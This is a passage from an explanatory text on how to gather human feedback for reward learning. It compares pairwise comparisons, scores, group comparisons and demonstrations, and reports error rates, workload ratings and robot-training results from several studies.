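Shah and colleagues also checked how well pooled answers recovered the items' true values in three of their online tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version of a task, estimated every item's value, and rescaled the values to between −1 and 1. Each cell gives the result for comparing, then for scoring.

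| Task | Average squared error | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.28 / 0.13 |
| City distances | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.55 / 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.51 / 0.30 |

Comparing gave a better order in all three tasks. It also gave a much smaller squared error for distances, but for the notes the difference was about as large as the margins of error. For spelling, single answers were about equally noisy in both versions and the squared errors were almost the same, as the theorem suggests. The distance results fit the theorem less well, because the revised error rates for single answers were also close but the squared errors were far apart. A few wild guesses could explain that.

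Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few questions with known answers before choosing between them. Calibrating Ruth on a known goal applies the same idea.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Shah and colleagues proved that the rate also stays the same if people pick the best of a few items instead of two. A larger set can still save time, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this with a fixed time limit. Ten experts spent 21 minutes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward by comparing pairs of clips, and 21 minutes using a map of all the clips that let them compare whole groups.

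| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The experts produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and the robot ended up with a higher reward in seven of the ten sessions. That could easily be luck, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance.

The extra preferences aren't all separate judgements. When an expert prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the program turns that one judgement into five pairs, so if the expert is wrong about the groups, several pairs may be wrong together. An earlier version used all 15 possible pairs, but the robots trained that way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

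Simulations helped separate the effect of the number of preferences from that of their quality. Over six tasks, simulated people who explored the clips and compared groups got a normalised reward 69.34% higher than those who compared pairs. When both had to provide the same number of preferences, the advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.08). When the program chose the groups instead, they gave worse results than pairs for an equal number of preferences. The benefit therefore seems to come from getting more preferences and from letting people find useful contrasts. The simulated explorers had an unfair advantage in finding those contrasts, because they used the true rewards to select clips ranging from bad to good.

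### What an answer costs

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the time and mental effort each question takes. Including time can reverse the order again. In the example with 20 routes and β = 3, a drive gives 0.88 bits and a comparison 0.72. If the drive takes ten minutes and the comparison 30 seconds, the first comparison gives about 16 times as much information per minute. But if Ruth is driving home anyway, the robot can watch without taking any more of her time, whereas every comparison interrupts her. In that case, even a very noisy drive is worth recording, as long as the robot doesn't give it too much weight.

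Comparisons don't clearly take less effort either. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their 12 participants with those of 12 people in the earlier study, who had moved the robot arm by hand. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, which wasn't a significant difference. Without the physical part, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparing spared people from pushing a heavy arm, but there was little sign that it took less mental effort. If a demonstration needed only a few key presses, even the physical advantage would mostly disappear.
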